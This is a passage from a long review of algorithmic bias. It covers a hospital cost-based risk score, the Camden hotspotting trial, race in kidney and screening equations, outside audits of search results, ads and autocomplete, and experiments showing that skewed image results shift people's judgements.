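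Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy also trained a model to predict who would be in the top tenth. It selected 10.7% of White people and 6.8% of Black people. They then gave some training records more weight to remove the link between race and high spending, without changing the labels. The retrained model selected 9.9% of White people and 11% of Black people, and the White and Black people it selected were closer in health than before. Balanced accuracy (the average of the model's accuracy on people with and without high costs) fell from about 73% to just over 71%.

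### How enrolment changes the proxy

Programmes that give patients extra care also change the cost of treating them. A nurse who visits regularly may order tests or notice an illness that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. A high bill may therefore mean something different for enrolled patients than for others.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, looked for this effect in the artificial records. They split cost and the number of chronic conditions into high and low at the 55th percentile, and treated the number of conditions as the true outcome. Among all patients, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those with low need and missed 38% of those with high need. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%.

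The difference is consistent with enrolment raising spending, but does not prove that it does. Doctors did not enrol patients at random, and they may have chosen people who would have cost more anyway. Only 452 of the 48,784 records belonged to enrolled patients, so the effect could hardly have changed the overall comparison between Black and White patients. Guerdan and colleagues also note that the original researchers had looked for a difference in the programme's effect on the two groups and found no sign of one. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that the bias finding probably stands. The problem is more serious for a developer who retrains a score on patients whom an earlier version selected, because the new label will partly reflect the old decisions.

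### Whether the sickest patients gain most

These studies all compare patients by need, but hospitals want to know which patients will benefit. The best-known test of whether intensive support helps very sick patients took place in Camden, a poor city in New Jersey. The Camden Coalition, a local organisation, had become famous for "hotspotting", or using hospital data to find the patients with the most admissions and giving them intensive help. Amy Finkelstein, Joseph Doyle and other researchers tested the programme on 800 patients with complex needs, according to *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials.

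The researchers recruited patients in hospital between 2014 and 2017. Each had at least one other admission in the previous six months, at least two chronic conditions, and further difficulties such as homelessness, addiction or a lack of social support. Half, chosen at random, received the programme. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home, went with them to medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The other half received ordinary care.

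In the results, published in 2020, 62.3% of the programme's patients returned to hospital within 180 days, compared with 61.7% of patients who received ordinary care. The margin of error included a reduction of up to six percentage points. The chance of a hospital admission fell by 38 percentage points among the programme's patients from the six months before enrolment to the six months after, but admissions fell about as much among the patients who received ordinary care. Without that control group, the programme would have looked very successful. People selected when they are at their worst tend to improve anyway, an effect called regression to the mean.

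AJMC's *Study Dissects Camden Coalition Results to Pinpoint Disconnect* describes a follow-up study that found the programme improved coordination of care between hospital stays but did not reduce readmissions. The obstacle may have been problems that coordination cannot solve, such as housing.

Some patients could also have benefited without this showing in the average result. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) tested this by re-analysing the trial data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*. They used information from before the trial to predict which patients would take an active part in the programme, and applied the same prediction to the control group so that they could compare similar patients. Among the fifth of patients most likely to take part, 19% of those assigned to the programme returned to hospital within 30 days, compared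 with 31% of the control group. At 180 days the figures were 53% and 66%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The comparison involved only 156 patients, the researchers examined several outcomes and cut-offs after the main result was known, and some of them worked for the Camden Coalition. The comparison also shows a problem with selecting patients by expected benefit. The group most likely to take part had smaller shares of Black patients (45% instead of 55%) and homeless patients (4% instead of 10%) than the full trial, and none of its members had been arrested in the previous six months. A hospital that allocated places by predicting who would take part could exclude people because their lives made it hard to keep appointments, which would be unfair if the programme could adapt to them.

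The null effect in Camden reduces the estimated harm from the biased score, because a patient who misses a place in a care programme that does not improve health loses little. It does not refute the finding of bias. The score would still have ranked sicker Black patients behind healthier White ones, and a hospital that used the same ranking for a more effective service would repeat the error. The Camden result also does not transfer directly to the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which drew on a broad population of primary care patients. The Camden patients were already in hospital and had severe social problems. In earlier trials, mostly with older patients, support after hospital discharge had cut readmissions by 15% to 45%.

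### Whether unequal rates are the problem

Coots and colleagues argue that discussion of bias in health care should start from whether decisions leave patients better or worse off, not, as it often does, from gaps between groups in how many people an algorithm selects or misses. Their lung cancer example showed that equal screening rates can harm patients, and the same reasoning applies to error rates.

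The harms of a scan include false alarms, invasive follow-up tests and time off work. Groups with more people just below the 2% screening threshold will have more missed cancers. Doctors would have to use a different threshold for each group to make the miss rates equal without changing the risk estimates.

| Group | People with lung cancer whom a 2% threshold misses | Threshold needed for every group to miss about 15% |
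|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 10% | 2.3% |

A Hispanic patient with a risk of 1.5% would now have a scan that is more likely to hurt than help. A Black patient with a risk of 2.2% would miss a worthwhile scan, as would some White patients just above 2%, and more Black patients with cancer would go unscreened than before. The change would harm some people in every group, even though the error rates looked fairer.

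Despite this critique, unequal error rates can still be a useful warning. The official American criteria use age and smoking history instead of a full risk estimate, and studies cited by Coots and colleagues found that these criteria miss a larger share of lung cancers in Black patients than in White patients. With the risk-based threshold, the miss rate is lowest for Black patients. This contrast suggests that the gap in error rates reflected a real flaw in the official criteria, which track risk poorly for Black patients. The remedy would be to estimate risk better, even if miss rates still differed between groups.

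Coots and colleagues agree that the care-management score has label bias. They call cost a poor proxy for need and say that choosing a better label can fix the problem. They object instead to treating unequal rates as proof of unfairness when the predicted outcome is the right one and the estimates are accurate.

Supporters of equal rates reply that the benefits and burdens of medical decisions should be shared equally between groups, and that this has value beyond the total health gained. Researchers attribute much of the higher rate of lung cancer among Black men to unequal access to care and greater exposure to carcinogens, and a rule that takes today's risks as given may leave those causes untouched. Their argument is weak when equal rates would mean giving people scans that are likely to harm them. It is stronger for scarce resources, where no threshold can serve everyone because one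 patient's gain is another's loss. Coots and colleagues concede that policymakers might reasonably prefer some parity in kidney transplants, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes came before a sicker White one. They want officials to make that choice openly instead of building it into a less accurate estimate of kidney function.

### Race in the kidney equations

Doctors can't easily measure how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, so they estimate it from a blood test, age, sex and other characteristics. Older equations also used race. For the same blood test result, they gave Black patients a higher estimate, which indicates healthier kidneys. Suppose the adjustment added 15% and a hospital referred patients for a transplant below an estimate of 20. A White patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same test result, age and sex would have an estimate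 of 20.7 and would not.

Critics argued that such adjustments made Black patients seem healthier than they were and treated race as a biological category. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt an equation that does not include race.

The economist Manski (2022) argued in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* that removing race from medical predictions would harm patients of all races. For example, suppose two patients differ only in race and have true diabetes risks of 1.2% and 2%. If screening is worthwhile above 1.5%, only the second should be tested. A formula without race, fitted to equal numbers of each group, would give both a risk of 1.6%, so both would be tested. According to Manski, race is useful here if it improves the prediction, even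 if it does not cause the disease or have a biological meaning.

The argument is valid under its assumptions, two of which are especially important. The first is that the model accurately predicts the right outcome. If the label is a biased proxy, adding race can make predictions of the true outcome worse, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved. The second is that one patient's treatment does not affect another's, which is false for a limited supply of donor kidneys.

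The size of the benefit from including race is uncertain too. Coots and colleagues built two simple diabetes models from a health survey of about 18,000 people, one with race and one without. The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. Yet the two models made the same screening recommendation for 94% of people, and by a rough measure of costs and benefits the model with race was only 0.2% better. Most people whose recommendation changed were probably close to the screening threshold, where being screened makes little difference.

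The most extensive evidence on the kidney equations comes from *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (2023), a review that Congress requested from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It includes 21 studies of attempts to reduce harm from the equations' race adjustment. Most studies of removing the adjustment found that more Black patients would be diagnosed with chronic or severe kidney disease. That could lead to earlier referral to specialists and make more Black patients eligible for a transplant.

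The change also has drawbacks. A lower estimate can make a patient ineligible for a medicine or a clinical trial, or lead a doctor to prescribe too low a dose. If the lower estimate is wrong, the patient loses treatment needlessly. According to Coots and colleagues, many hospitals first improvised by using the estimate for White patients for everyone, which typically understated Black patients' kidney function.

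Eligibility also does not guarantee a kidney. In 2021 the average wait for one from a deceased donor was five years, and more than half of the people on the list were expected to die or leave it before receiving a transplant. Earlier eligibility could help Black patients join the list sooner, but it does not increase the number of kidneys available.

Better measurement may resolve part of the dispute. Researchers have developed an equation for estimating kidney function that replaces race with cystatin C, a substance measured in the blood. Coots and colleagues report that its estimates are approximately calibrated for both Black and non-Black patients. At least for kidney function, this avoids the choice between using race and accepting a less accurate estimate.

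### How common the problem is

The AHRQ review also found 17 studies of how algorithms used across health care affect racial and ethnic disparities. The studies covered 18 algorithms. Eleven found that the algorithms might maintain or worsen disparities, five that they might reduce them, and one that they had no effect. The tools that could worsen disparities included severity scores used to ration critical care in an emergency. A score for allocating donor lungs reduced disparities by making decisions more consistent.

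Whether a tool used race did not reliably indicate whether it was harmful or helpful. Of the four studies of algorithms that used race, three found an actual or potential reduction in disparities. One of these algorithms was a revised kidney allocation system, whose designers had included race to counter existing inequality.

Researchers tend to study tools that already look suspicious, so these counts do not show that about two thirds of all health-care algorithms are biased. Only seven of the 58 studies in the whole review used an algorithm to manage patients or reported what happened to them, and the others estimated what would happen. When the reviewers extended their search to September 2023, they had 63 studies, of which 51 were modelling exercises and one was a randomised trial.

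Heart disease provides further examples of a poorly chosen label. An early score predicted only coronary heart disease, so it missed part of the risk for Black people, who had higher rates of heart failure. Another score, for patients hospitalized with heart failure, predicts a lower risk of death for Black patients because fewer of them died in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest this may be because the Black patients in the data had unusually good access to care. Patients were more likely to enter a specialist heart ward if they had already seen a cardiologist, which fewer Black patients had done. The score might underestimate Black patients' risk in a hospital that serves poorer patients.

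The Department of Veterans Affairs runs a national health system for former members of the US armed forces. Its Care Assessment Need score predicts hospital admission and death rather than cost, and does not include race. The department calculates the score every week for more than five million veterans, according to Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Racial Equity in the Veterans Health Administration Care Assessment Needs Risk Score*. Even so, *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* cites an early analysis suggesting that the score identifies too few Black veterans at high risk of death within a year.

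Age appears to be the cause. It influences the one-year prediction of death more than any other input, but Black veterans die younger on average, so a model that relies heavily on age can give a younger Black veteran too low a score. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* reports that the gap in scores disappeared when researchers compared Black and White veterans of the same age, and that differences in their other illnesses did not explain it. The team tried reweighting the data and fitting separate models by race, but neither closed the gap in false negative rates. The researchers concluded that they probably needed more detailed information about veterans' social circumstances.

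Death measures health much more directly than cost does, so this case shows that replacing a poor label does not remove every source of bias. A score's accuracy can also change while it is in use. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) examined a version of the veterans' score that the department had trained on records from 2016 and introduced in January 2019. The department had also used risk categories from that version to judge the quality of care, so an error in the score could affect both which patients clinics noticed and how the department assessed those clinics.

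## Search results recorded from outside

Researchers who study search engines rarely have the inside access that made the hospital study possible, so they enter queries, save the results and look for patterns. Since 2009, these outside audits have recorded pornographic results for "black girls", adverts suggesting arrest records beside Black people's names, and pictures of chief executives that included few women.

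### What an outsider can record

A search engine copies pages from the web and builds an index of their contents. When someone types a query, a ranking formula orders the matching pages using many signals, including links from other pages and the clicks of earlier users. A separate system chooses the adverts, and another suggests completions as the user types.

An outsider can save the suggestions, links, pictures and adverts that a search engine displays, and note the date, the place and whether they were logged in, but they cannot see the ranking rules, the information the company holds about the user, what other people clicked, or the full pool of pages from which the engine chose. If nine of the first ten results are offensive, the saved page does not show whether nine tenths of the matching pages on the web are offensive too, or only a hundredth are and the engine promoted them.

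### Noble's searches for "black girls"

The best-known work of this kind is Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). Noble, who worked in advertising before she became a scholar of information, argues that private commercial interests and the dominance of a few companies lead search engines to favour whiteness and discriminate against people of colour, especially women.

In 2009 a friend suggested that Noble search Google for "black girls", and the results stunned her. In 2011 she tried the phrase again while looking for activities for her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins. According to her chapter *A Society, Searching*, the first page was full of pornography, although she had typed no sexual word. She had expected her history of reading Black feminist texts to change the results, but it had not.

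In an extract from her book that Time published, Noble counts words on the first page of results. A crude word for female genitals appeared four times, "sugary" twice, and "porn star", "hard-core" and "teen" once each. She opened the top unpaid result and the first advert, then interpreted the wording of the results and adverts in light of older stereotypes of Black women in American media. This is close reading, which scholars also use for films and song lyrics. She did not draw a random sample of queries, and described her evidence as "only a handful of illustrative searches".

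Noble's explanation is mainly commercial. Google earns money from advertisers, who choose keywords and pay when someone clicks. Website owners also hire specialists in search engine optimisation, who adjust a site's wording and links to raise its unpaid ranking. An industry with money and experience can therefore dominate the results for a phrase that describes a group of people. Google handled about two thirds of searches in 2012, so people misrepresented in its results could not easily avoid the effects by using another search engine.

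An invented example shows how a formula with no reference to race could produce such a page. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treated a link to a page as something like a vote for it. Suppose 300 pornographic sites use the phrase "black girls" in their titles and link to one another, while a youth club for Black girls has links from 12 other sites. A formula that relies heavily on links will put the pornographic sites first. If users then click the top results, their clicks may keep those sites there.

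Noble's evidence is consistent with this account but does not test it, because she had no figures for the links, clicks or spending behind the pages she saved. She also argues that advertising influences results that do not look like adverts. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had warned as students that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers. Their warning shows that the incentive existed, but a saved page cannot show whether an advertiser's payments changed the ranking of an unpaid result.

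### Google's changes and the dispute over the book

Google often answered complaints by saying that its software determined the results. It gave this answer when Jewish organisations objected that a search for "Jew" returned antisemitic sites, and suggested searching for "Jews" or "Jewish people" instead. In 2012 Noble still found a mixture of antisemitic and informative sites, with a link to Google's explanation at the bottom of the page. Yet Google could also remove results. In 2002 Benjamin Edelman and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard had concluded that it was filtering out neo-Nazi sites to comply with laws in countries such as Germany and France.

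Noble criticised the results for "black girls" in a magazine article in 2012, and about five months later pornography no longer dominated the first page. She does not claim that the article caused the change. Google blocked sexually explicit adverts in 2014.

In June 2016, Kabir Ali, a teenager in Virginia, posted a video of two image searches. "Three black teenagers" returned police mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. According to Noble, Google described the results as an anomaly beyond its control. Someone later posted altered results that included an image of a white teenager as a criminal and more wholesome pictures of Black teenagers.

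The geographer Ryan Burns, a sympathetic reader of Noble's book, pointed out in *Book Review Symposium* (2019) that readers never see an algorithm, only screenshots of results. Companies test several versions of their software at once, so it is hard to say which part produced a given page. Burns also questioned how much of each page reflected Google's data about the person searching. He suggested that the web itself was already racist, in which case search engines might only make that racism easier to see. He still agreed with Noble that search should become a public resource.

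Noble (2019), in *Author's reply*, argued that search engines show "a slice, a racist and sexist slice", rather than a mirror of society, because they promote content that attracts clicks and profit. She added that reproducing and amplifying racist views would not be responsible even if a majority held them. She defended close reading by arguing that a critic can interpret a music video without knowing how the camera works. She accepted that computational methods could have measured racism and sexism online, but doubted that this would have made her argument clearer.

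Noble has good grounds for holding Google responsible. Other results replaced the pornographic ones within months, and the web's content or the public's interests are unlikely to have changed so much in that time. Google probably had other pages to show and a way to rank them higher. Personalisation is also unlikely to explain the pornographic results, since they persisted despite her reading history.

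Her method is less suited to showing how common such results were, or how much worse they were for Black girls than for other girls. In 2013 she found that results for Asian, Latina and white girls also sexualised or commercialised them, or treated them as curiosities. Yet the publisher's description of the book says that results for "white girls" are "radically different" from those for "black girls". Without a count of comparable results for each group, readers cannot judge the size of the difference.

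That description caused a public dispute in February 2018. Alexander Magoun, a historian at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, said on the organisation's Twitter account that a search had not produced the predicted results. Scholars criticised his remarks as dismissive, according to History News Network's *Was This Technology historian plagiarized*. He later apologised and admitted that he had not read the book. The columnist Ferguson defended the remarks as a fact check in *In Search of Black and White*. A 2018 search could correct a description written in the present tense, but it could not refute a page saved in 2011.

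### Arrest adverts beside people's names

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, noticed that a search for her own name produced an advert asking whether she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records but had no arrest record for her. It did have arrest records for three women called Jill, but its adverts on searches for their names did not mention arrest.

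Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested this observation systematically. She took 63 first names, mostly from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious résumés and a study of California birth records. She then found real people with those names through searches such as "Ebony PhD" and a website that lists people's online profiles. Photographs suggested that the first names predicted race with 88% accuracy for Black-associated names and 96% for white-associated ones.

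Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on Reuters, a news site that carried adverts supplied by Google. The table shows the number of Instant Checkmate adverts and the share that contained the word "arrest".

| Site and type of first name | Names searched | Instant Checkmate adverts | Adverts with "arrest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, Black-associated | 835 | 488 | 60% |
| Reuters, white-associated | 1,349 | 638 | 48% |
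| Google, Black-associated | 835 | 366 | 92% |
| Google, white-associated | 1,349 | 66 | 80% |

On the Reuters website, an advert beside a Black-associated name was 25% more likely to mention arrest than one beside a white-associated name. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 studies. Neutral wording appeared in 40% of adverts for Black-associated names and 52% of those for white-associated names, a ratio of 0.77. This is just below the four-fifths threshold from employment law, although that rule does not formally apply to these adverts.

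The adverts differed in how often they appeared as well as in their wording. On Google, the company's adverts appeared for about 44 of every 100 Black-associated names and only 5 of every 100 white-associated ones. Counting only adverts that mentioned arrest, the figures were 40 and 4. Most of this gap comes from how often the adverts appeared rather than from their wording.

The share of adverts containing the word "arrest" varied widely between individual names. On Reuters, the word appeared in 81% of the adverts for people called Dustin, a white-associated name, but in only 30% of those for people called Aisha. An arrest advert also appeared beside the name of Claire McCaskill, a United States senator, below an advert for her campaign. The wording could also change from one search to another. The company's adverts appeared on both sites for 228 names, and the text differed between the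 sites for 186 of them. A few screenshots could therefore have led to very different conclusions, so the large sample matters.

To explain the pattern, Sweeney described how Google delivered adverts. An advertiser supplied the names that should trigger an advert, one or more versions of the text, and a bid for each click. Google ran an auction between advertisers. If an advertiser had supplied several texts, Google's software at first treated them as equally good, then showed a text more often if people clicked on it.

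Suppose two ad texts, one mentioning an arrest and one neutral, each appear 1,000 times beside Black-associated names, and readers click the arrest text 12 times and the neutral text 10 times. If the software then shows the texts in proportion to their clicks, the arrest text will get 55% of later showings. If it always shows the text with more clicks, the arrest text will get all of them. The opposite can happen with white-associated names if readers click the neutral text slightly more often. A small difference in clicks can therefore become a large difference in which ads appear, even if the advertiser supplied the same texts for both groups of names.

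Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had given Google the same advert texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. Google said that it did no racial profiling. If both statements were true, learning from clicks would be a likely cause of the difference in wording, but Sweeney had no records of clicks or bids and could not confirm this. A difference in clicks between texts also would not directly explain why the company's adverts appeared so much less often for white-associated names on Google. Bids, budgets and the company's choice of names could all have contributed.

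### Suggested questions

In *Why do white people have thin lips?*, Baker and Potts (2013) examined autocomplete, the feature that suggests the rest of a query. They entered question words with the names of social groups, as in "why are blacks", and saved Google's suggestions. This produced 2,690 questions about 12 groups, which they sorted by the quality each one mentioned.

The stereotypes differed by group. Questions about Muslims and Jewish people often concerned their appearance or behaviour, while those about white people concerned their sexual attitudes. The most negative stereotypes were about Black people, gay people and men, according to *In the press*, a post by CASS, the language research centre at Lancaster University where the study originated. Since that list includes men, negative suggestions do not seem to be limited to groups with little power. An insulting question about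 men may still do less damage than one about a group that already faces discrimination.

Baker and Potts thought the suggestions appeared because many people had typed those questions before. In a passage quoted in HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*, they added that popular questions would probably attract more clicks and so remain popular. This feedback loop is plausible, but the study had no data on how often people typed or clicked anything. The results also do not show how often ordinary users encounter such stereotypes, because someone who types "why are" followed by the name of a group is already asking for a generalisation.

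Google used the same explanation as a legal defence when Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, went to court over suggestions that linked her name with a rumour about prostitution. Digital Trends' *Can an algorithm be racist* reports that the company argued it should not be liable because its software had predicted the terms from earlier users' searches. In May 2013 a German court said that Google must ensure its suggestions are not offensive or defamatory, according to a BBC report quoted in CASS's *Beyond 'auto-complete search forms'* (2013). Baker and Potts made a milder proposal, to let users flag offensive suggestions and to hide those that drew enough complaints.

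Later that year a United Nations advertising campaign printed real search suggestions over the mouths in portraits of women, including that women should "stay at home" and "be slaves". The campaign presented the suggestions as evidence of public attitudes. Noble objected that this blamed users and ignored the company that had chosen to display them. Users and the company can share responsibility, because a search engine that suggests a question spreads it to people who were not going to ask it.

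### Counting people in image results

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the share of women in Google's image results for 45 occupations with the share of women who did each job. It used the top 100 results from searches made in July 2013. Women made up 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives, according to Langston (2015), a University of Washington press writer.

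The study found two patterns. The first was stereotype exaggeration, in which the pictures for an occupation show a larger majority of men or women than the occupation has. If 80% of the workers in a job are men, for example, 85% of the people pictured might be. The second was that women were slightly underrepresented on average across the 45 occupations. The two patterns reinforce each other in jobs done mostly by men and partly cancel out in jobs done mostly by women.

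Software makes larger audits possible by classifying images more quickly. Pew Research Center (2018) used it to estimate whether each person in more than 10,000 images, covering 105 occupations, was male or female. However, the software may make mistakes, and it reduces gender to two categories inferred from appearance. If it misclassifies women more often than men, the audit may report a false gender gap in the search results or hide a real one.

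Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, examined race as well as gender and compared image search results with the American workforce of 2020. They estimated that if half the workers in an occupation were women, 42% of the people pictured would be women, and that if 22% of the workers were people of colour, 16% of those pictured would be people of colour. They found little improvement in the representation of women since the study by Kay and colleagues.

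In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, along with billions of words from the same sites. The images covered 3,495 social categories, including occupations such as "nurse" and "banker" and many other social roles. Associations with one gender were stronger in the images than in the text, and women were more under-represented in the images than in the text, census data or public opinion. Because the pattern appeared on several sites, Google's ranking is unlikely to be its only cause.

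### Choosing a benchmark

A count is evidence of bias only when compared with a baseline. For "CEO", the obvious baseline is the actual workforce. A random sample of 100 American chief executives would include about 27 women, and 95% of such samples would include between 18 and 36, so 11 is far too few to be explained by chance.

But the answer depends on which chief executives are counted. The 27% includes the heads of many small organisations. At the time, women led fewer than 5% of the 500 largest American companies, whose leaders appear most often in the news, and by that standard 11% is too high. Google also serves many countries whose workforces may be quite different from the American one.

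Some critics would prefer equal numbers of men and women. This would avoid presenting existing inequality as natural and might suit someone who wants a general illustration of the job, but it would mislead a user who wants to know who does the job now. A search engine could instead try to match each user's intent, but a one-word query rarely reveals it. Kay and colleagues found that people rated image results higher when the images matched the stereotype of an occupation, so a company that judged quality only by such ratings would have a reason to keep the stereotypes.

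These benchmarks conflict, so choosing between them partly means deciding what image search is for. Sean Munson, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2015) that designers might reach different conclusions, but he wanted them to make conscious choices. Workforce figures are still the most useful starting point for an audit because anyone can check them. Results that exaggerate an existing imbalance are also harder to defend than results that reproduce it.

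Queries about beauty or about girls have no workforce figure to check against, but an auditor can compare two queries that differ in one word, as Ali did with the teenagers. Araujo, Meira and Almeida compared image results for "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman" in many countries. In the United States, 80% of the women pictured as beautiful were white, according to the news site ATTN:. Of the women pictured as ugly, about 60% were white and 30% were Black, and the women in this group tended to be older. The comparison shows that the results linked beauty with race and age, and it does so without anyone having to decide what the correct percentage would be.

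### Where the bias enters

At least four mechanisms can produce results like these, and they call for different remedies. The table shows the evidence for each.

| Mechanism | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The pages and pictures available on the web | Guilbeault and colleagues found similar gender gaps on several sites | How far ranking adds to the gap |
| Learning from users' clicks and searches | Sweeney described how click learning could change the wording of adverts; Baker and Potts proposed a similar loop for suggestions | Actual clicks and searches, which neither study had |
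| Advertisers' keywords, bids and budgets | Sweeney found that one company's adverts appeared far more often for Black-associated names on Google | Which names the company chose and what it bid |
| Decisions to suppress or change particular results | Noble recorded changes after public criticism, and Google filtered neo-Nazi sites | Whether staff changed single queries or the general formula |

The first mechanism is the hardest for a search company to remove, but the company can limit its effect. If 15% of suitable pictures of engineers show women, a neutral selection of 100 would include about 15 such pictures. If only five appear, the ranking has made the gap worse. To separate the ranking's effect from that of the available pictures, an outsider needs to estimate the share of available pictures that show women, perhaps from photo libraries or from several search engines that cover much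 the same web. Most early studies compared results with the workforce instead, so they measured the combined effect.

A search company can test the effects of learning from clicks more easily than outside researchers can. It could show the competing texts or pictures in random order for a short time, count the clicks, and check whether its software had exaggerated the differences in clicks. For adverts, it could also compare what each advertiser requested with what users saw. Sweeney's evidence is a strong reason to run such a test, but she could not run it herself.

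### Whether the early results still appear

The original results for "black girls" had disappeared well before Noble's book was published. Noble ran the search at least once a month and recorded the change in 2012. In March 2018, the top result for the *Digital Trends* journalist Luke Dormehl was Black Girls Code, an organisation that teaches programming. This is consistent with Noble's record, though one person's search cannot show what everyone saw. The results for "three black teenagers" also changed soon after Ali's video spread.

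Sweeney expected her results to be equally short-lived because online advertising is easy to change. Before announcing them, she therefore saved further adverts for all 2,184 names from 30 websites, repeating each search 50 times. Other researchers can use such an archive to check a finding after the company has altered the system.

The image studies suggest that broad patterns in search results last longer than the individual results that cause scandals. A company can correct the results for one query once they become embarrassing, but a modest shortage of women across dozens of occupations attracts less attention. Metaxa and colleagues still found that shortage about seven years after Kay and colleagues ran their searches. A researcher who repeated only the famous queries might therefore wrongly conclude that the problem had disappeared.

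Researchers have also turned to other services. *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (2024) notes that most earlier studies of autocomplete covered general search engines, especially Google. Correcting a problem on one service does not necessarily correct it on another.

Search engines now often place an answer written by a language model above the links. This makes outside audits harder, because the wording can change each time someone asks the same question. A stereotype in the answer may come from the pages the engine retrieved, from the model's training data or from the way the model summarised its sources. An auditor can repeat each query many times, change only the group it names, and save the cited pages with the answer. If the cited pages do not contain the stereotype, the model probably added it. If they do, the auditor still needs to know which other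 pages the engine could have used.

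## Experiments on search users and language models

Researchers can use saved search results to see whether a group is missing or misrepresented, but they need experiments to learn whether the results change how people think or act. In these experiments, they show people different versions of a results page and compare their answers. Others have tested language models, the software behind chatbots, in a similar way by changing only the patient's group in a medical case. Skewed image results change people's judgements immediately afterwards, but there is little evidence about how long the change lasts. Language models tested in 2025 gave different medical advice depending on the patient's group, although nobody has shown how often such differences affect real patients.

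### Estimating how many women do a job

Kay and colleagues, who counted women in Google image results for occupations, also tested whether such pictures influence people. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. They also asked about each job's prestige, growth and typical education to disguise the study's purpose. The paper does not include the number of participants.

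Two weeks later, participants returned and saw a page of eight pictures for each occupation. The researchers had altered the mix of men and women, so that some pages showed only men and others only women. Participants chose a picture for an imaginary business presentation and then answered the original questions again. In percentage points, their answers fitted this formula:

later estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × earlier estimate + 0.07 × share of women on the page

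If someone first estimated that 30% of workers in an occupation were women, the formula predicts a later estimate of 32% if women made up 10% of the pictures, and 35% if they made up half. Changing the pictures from all men to all women would raise the estimate by seven points. The effect is small but statistically significant (P < 0.01).

Participants gave their first estimate two weeks before seeing the pictures, which presumably made them less likely to repeat an answer they remembered. They gave the second estimate immediately after seeing the pictures, so the effect could have disappeared within an hour, and the two-week gap is not evidence that it lasted two weeks.

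### Pictures and hiring choices

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 American participants a page of image results for each of four trades that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). They chose unfamiliar trades because people already have some idea of how many nurses or engineers are women, which limits how much they can learn from a page of pictures. On some pages 90% of the people were men, as in Google's results for the word "person" in countries such as Turkey. On others half were men, as in the results for countries such as Iceland. The researchers assigned each trade to one kind of page at random, so every participant could see both kinds.

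After a balanced page, participants named a woman as the more likely worker 58% of the time, compared with 31% after a male-dominated page. They then saw pictures of a male and a female applicant and had to hire one. The paper's test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 64% of the time after a balanced page and 39% after a male-dominated one.

Most of the change in beliefs came from the balanced pages. Before seeing any pictures, participants tended to assume the workers were men, and the male-dominated pages barely changed that assumption. The experiment is therefore better evidence that balanced results can weaken a stereotype than that skewed results create one. A second experiment, with 137 people, compared pages showing 90% men with pages showing 70% women. Both moved beliefs in the expected direction, but the mostly female pages had about three times the effect. In a third,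 with 128 people, participants were about 33 percentage points more likely to hire the woman after seeing a page with mostly women than after one with mostly men.

These effects are much larger than the one Kay and colleagues found. Raising the share of women on the page from 10% to 50% increased the share of participants who expected a woman by 27 percentage points. Based on Kay and colleagues' results, the same change would shift an estimate for a familiar occupation by about three points. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that pictures influence people less when they already know something about the occupation. Participants in the hiring task also had only a picture to judge. They answered the same questions before and after each page, so some may have guessed the study's purpose. Vlasceanu and Amodio call the work a proof of concept and accept that real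 decisions are often more complex.

### Pictures compared with text

Guilbeault and colleagues had participants use Google itself instead of a prepared page. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished the task. Each person in two of the groups looked up 22 occupations chosen at random from a list of 54. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each occupation, while the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

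The pictures were far more likely than the descriptions to indicate a gender, because a writer can describe a doctor's work without mentioning the doctor's sex. Ratings from participants who searched for pictures averaged 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group, a difference of 3% of the scale's full length. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 among participants who searched for text and −0.62 among those who searched for pictures.

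Participants were randomly assigned to search for pictures, so there is good evidence that the search task caused the difference in ratings. But the experiment compared pictures with text rather than skewed pictures with balanced ones, so it cannot show how much the ratings would have changed if Google had ranked the same pictures differently.

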